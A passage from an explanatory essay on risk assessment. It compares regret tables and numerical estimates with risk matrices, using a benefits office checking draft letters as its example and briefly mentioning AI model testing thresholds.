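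| Option | 1% of drafts wrong | 5% wrong | 15% wrong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 300 | 900 | 510 |
| Quick read | 130 | 250 | 550 | 160 |
| Full comparison | 306 | 330 | 390 | 246 |

The quick read looks robust across the listed futures because it is never much worse than the best choice. If the office adds a future in which 30% of drafts are wrong, the quick read's largest regret rises to 520 and the full comparison becomes the better choice by this measure. Leaving a future off the list has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the method still requires some judgement about likelihood.

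The table may be most useful for finding the point at which the best option changes. Here, the full comparison becomes cheaper than the quick read once about 8% of drafts contain errors. The office could start with the quick read, recheck a sample every month and switch if the error rate reaches 8%. An AI company could similarly decide in advance which test result would make it restrict a model. But the table depends on a price for wrong letters, so it can't be used to decide how to treat a harm that people refuse to price.

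### When a matrix is the better choice

Of the four obstacles to measurement, numerical estimates help most with the missing accident record, provided that people can observe or test the steps that lead to a disaster. This is possible for ransomware attacks, but for much less of a catastrophic loss of control. Estimates can also help with systems that change. Once experts have linked scores on a benchmark to a risk, an analyst can update the estimate with a new model's score without consulting them again. This works only until AI can do every task in the benchmark, and the experts' answers also go out of date as attackers and defenders adapt.

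A total in dollars can hide the other two obstacles without removing them. It looks complete even if it covers nine scenarios out of hundreds, and it doesn't show who decided what a harm was worth. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods may produce only a lower limit for the risk. A lower limit can help a company choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release. They also suggested comparing several models built on different assumptions. Even when the models give different estimates of the damage, it is useful to know if they all predict that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another.

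Jackson and colleagues warn that a more complex model can give a false sense of accuracy when data are sparse. If an estimate that reflects the uncertainty covers four categories on a matrix, the office might as well mark all four and use the month saved on modelling to test a safeguard. A matrix is also the better choice when a team has 20 very different risks to sort in an afternoon, or when the people affected need to dispute how the office ranks one kind of harm against another. They can challenge a severity table written in plain words more easily than a simulation.

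Estimating numbers is worth the effort when the office can count cases, has to add risks together or must choose between safeguards that a matrix would put in the same cell. Cox preferred quantitative models for similar reasons. One example is the misread rule that could cost 9,000 claimants a month's benefit. The office could estimate the number of wrong letters as a range, keep the data leak on the matrix with a note that knowledge about it is weak, and give the city council the error rates for Somali speakers without converting them into money.
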